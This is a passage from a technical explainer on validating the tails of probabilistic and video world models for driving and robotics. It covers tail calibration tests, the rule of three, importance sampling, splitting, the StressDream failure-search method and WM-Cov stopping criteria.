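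A tail quantile plot shows the same misfit. The engineer sorts the largest residuals and plots each against the value the model predicts for that rank. In the wall example, the 100th largest of 10,000 residuals is typically near 2.6σ, where the Gaussian predicts 2.3σ. The tenth largest is near 5.9σ instead of 3.1σ, so the points curve away from the diagonal. This curve is more informative than the last point, because the largest disturbance varies widely between logs, falling between 9σ and 35σ in nine out of ten.

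### Weighted scores and tail indices

Some scores give extra weight to extremes. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score is

∫ w(x) [F(x) − 1(y ≤ x)]² dx,

where 1(y ≤ x) is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. Setting w to 1 above a threshold and 0 below it restricts the score to the tail. This sounds ideal, but with a threshold of 3σ in the wall example, the Gaussian scores only about 0.2% worse than the true distribution, although it predicts a fifth of the real exceedances.

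The censored likelihood score is a tail-weighted version of NLL that treats everything below the threshold as one outcome. It separates the two distributions better, by 0.056 per step. Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem also covers weighted scores, so they can help rank models but can't prove that a model has the tail right.

The last test compares the tail index of the logged disturbances with that of samples drawn from the model. The Hill estimate from the 100 largest logged disturbances is 2.8, with a 95% interval of about 2.2 to 3.4. The same estimator, applied to the same share of the model's samples, gives about 8 for the Gaussian and 4.0 for the Student-t with ν = 5, so the test usually rejects both. Using the same procedure for the log and the samples avoids comparing a biased estimate with an exact theoretical value.

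In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) applied counts and z-values to UK wind forecasts. They tested simple formulas, neural networks that output a distribution's parameters, and generative models. All three had the wrong tail, so extra flexibility did not fix it. Adding a penalty for tail errors to the training loss made forecasts more reliable for extreme winds but less reliable for ordinary winds.

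### Where the tests lose their power

The wall example is easy because only one quantity matters and its distribution never changes. When the tail depends on the state, errors in different states can cancel. Suppose the vehicle spends 1% of its steps on ice, and crosses a limit once in 100 steps there and once in 10,000 steps elsewhere. A model that predicts one crossing in 5,000 steps everywhere has a ratio of almost exactly 1, but it underestimates the risk on ice 50-fold.

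Allen and colleagues recommend sorting the steps into bins by situation and testing each bin separately. This reveals the error if the bins separate ice from dry road, but a log of 10,000 steps contains only about one crossing on ice. Ten crossings would require about 100,000 steps, and splitting the bins by each further variable that affects the risk leaves fewer steps in each.

A model with many dimensions can pass every test of each dimension alone and still get their combination wrong. If each of two wheels slips once in 1,000 steps, they slip together once in a million steps when the slips are independent, but once in 1,000 when they share a cause. Tests of each wheel alone can't distinguish these cases. Testing 1,000 combinations with a 1% false-alarm rate will produce about ten false alarms, so it is better to choose the combinations in advance, starting with the quantities that the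 safety constraint limits.

The log may contain no examples of failure in a rare mode, and neither a quantile plot nor a tail index can reveal a failure that isn't in the log.

### The rule of three

A log without failures still limits how common they can be. If n independent trials all succeed, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability p is about 3/n, because the probability of n successes, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% when np is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it applied to the satellite errors above.

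Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs. At ten steps a second, 3 million steps take only 83 hours, but successive steps are far from independent. The test takes 139 days of driving if each trial is a four-second scene, and more than 340 years if each is an hour-long trip.

### Searching the model for failures

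Simulated trials are easier to run than real ones, but a video model that needs 23 seconds per clip would still take over two years to generate 3 million of them on one machine. Engineers therefore make failures more common in the simulation and correct for it afterwards.

**Importance sampling** draws from a distribution q in which failures are common and weights each sample by p/q, where p is the model's own distribution. In the wall example, a disturbance beyond 5σ has a probability of 0.00000029 under the Gaussian model. If the simulator draws from a Gaussian centred on 5σ instead, half the samples exceed the limit. With 1,000 samples, the weighted estimate has a typical error of about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 600 million draws for the same precision.

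The estimate of the model's probability is precise, but the real probability is 5,600 times higher. Importance sampling can also estimate even the model's probability badly, because the weights of all the steps multiply over a long rollout, and a few rollouts can determine the whole estimate.

**Splitting** divides the path to a failure into stages. The simulator runs many rollouts, keeps those that come closest to the limit, and continues several copies of each with fresh randomness. The failure probability is the product of the stage probabilities, so six stages with probability one in ten each give one in a million. Under ideal conditions, 1,000 rollouts per stage estimate this probability to within about 23%, whereas ordinary sampling would need nearly 20 million rollouts for the same accuracy.

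Splitting copies rollouts that come close to failure. It works well when a displacement builds up over many steps, as in a Gaussian model. With fat-tailed disturbances, a single jump usually causes the failure, so there are few such rollouts to copy. There are also few when a tyre loses grip without warning.

### StressDream

**Steering** uses gradients to look for a harmful outcome directly. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, do this with video world models based on diffusion. With deterministic denoising, the initial noise, the past images and the actions together determine the whole video, so one can search for noise that leads to a failure. Their method, published in June 2026, works as follows:

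1. Describe the event in words, such as a collision or spilled coffee beans.
2. Draw random noise and generate a video from it.
3. Ask a vision–language model whether the event happens in the video, and take the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no" as the score.
4. Adjust the noise to raise the score, and repeat 10 to 20 times.

StressDream applies the gradient for the finished video directly to the noise, which saves memory because an exact gradient would have to pass back through about 50 denoising steps. On a robot model where both gradients could be computed, only the approximate gradient raised the score.

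Unrestricted search soon produces noise unlike any used in training, and the videos become unrealistic. StressDream therefore penalises noise that does not look like a typical random draw. The driving model's noise has 921,600 components, and a vector of that many independent Gaussian values almost always has a length close to √921,600 = 960. One penalty keeps the length near that value, a second discourages correlations between components, and a third keeps any spatial frequency from dominating.

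Seo and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car whose true dynamics they knew. The car drives at a constant speed, and at each step its steering may reverse at random, with probability 0.2 according to the paper and 0.4 according to the project page, *Naughty Dubins Car*. It fails if it enters a circle of radius 25 cm. They trained a world model on 4,000 random trajectories, then took 5,000 new cases, each a starting point and an action sequence, and ran each case 10,000 times under the true dynamics. At least one run failed in 2,147 of the 5,000 cases.

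StressDream found a failure in 88.8% of the cases where one was possible, and found none in 92.8% of the others. Without the penalties, it produced many more false alarms. Taking the worst of ten random samples often missed failures.

If a failure never occurs in 10,000 runs, its probability could still be as high as about 0.03%, by the rule of three. Some of the roughly 205 false alarms may be real failures that are rarer than that. The test is still good evidence that steering can find what a model contains, though the system tested was much simpler than a road.

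StressDream raised the share of failures detected on larger models from 54% to 94%. Seo and colleagues also used it to improve a robot policy. They gave a tenth of the usual training weight to demonstrations that steering could turn into failures, and the policy's success rate over six tasks rose from 39% to 71%. But the search is slow, taking about half an hour for twenty steps with the driving model on one high-end graphics processor.

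### What a search can't establish

A search finds only failures that the model can produce. Seo and colleagues showed this with the driving model Vista. After they fine-tuned it on data that included collisions, StressDream could steer it to a crash. The original Vista produced no crash even when steered, and in one example the other vehicle vanished. An engineer who searched only the original model might conclude that the car was safe.

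Even when the model contains a failure, the search may miss it. StressDream makes small adjustments to its starting noise and explores only the region nearby. It can also raise the vision–language model's score without meaningfully changing the video.

Finding a failure by steering the noise also doesn't show how often the model would generate it. StressDream's penalties keep the noise's overall statistics typical, but they don't limit how improbable the change is. Moving a typical noise vector by 20 standard deviations in a single direction lengthens it from 960 to only 960.2, well within StressDream's limits. Random sampling would produce a shift that large in that direction less than once in 10⁸⁸ draws. The model might therefore generate a steered crash once every thousand clips or practically never.

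Importance sampling avoids this problem because the engineer knows the sampling distribution q and can calculate the weights. StressDream returns only the worst video it found. An engineer could centre a new sampling distribution on the noise that produced that video and weight the results, but this would estimate how often the failure happens in the model, and the engineer would still need to check that frequency against real data.

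### When generated tests cover enough

Since no search is exhaustive, engineers need a rule for when to stop. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose one in *WM-Cov* for tests of driving systems inside world models and other generative simulators. They distinguish the conditions a tester requested, the conditions the simulator produced, and the runs that count as valid evidence. A generated crash counts only if it is plausible, can be replayed and is relevant to the driving system, and repeats of the same failure add little.

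Testing can stop when, over a recent window of runs,

- coverage of the requested conditions has almost stopped growing;
- few new kinds of valid failure appear;
- the uncertainty interval for the failure probability is narrow enough;
- the share of artefacts is low, and no required condition is missing.

A test of the tail needs to separate valid crashes from invalid ones. Of 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator, Cui and colleagues classed 690 as artefacts, 299 as valid dangerous situations and 230 as valid failures of the driving system. In a separate test with a world model that generates camera images, they requested 360 drives, using two driving systems and six sets of conditions. The model generated 304 of them in full, and longer drives were more often incomplete. In one group, a driving system never responded, so counting those drives as safe would have been a serious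 error.

Deciding which events count is partly subjective. When the researchers checked 141 events a second time, the labels matched exactly in only 41% of cases, mainly because of disagreements over duplicates. The labels did match on which events were artefacts.

When to stop testing depends most on how narrow the interval for the failure probability has to be. In one demonstration on an artificial set of runs, Cui and colleagues' method stopped after 66 runs because no new kinds of failure were appearing. Even if those runs had been independent and random, a failure that never appeared in them could still occur in up to 4.5% of drives, by the rule of three. To support an upper limit of one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million valid runs, plus evidence that failures occur as often in the simulator as on the road.
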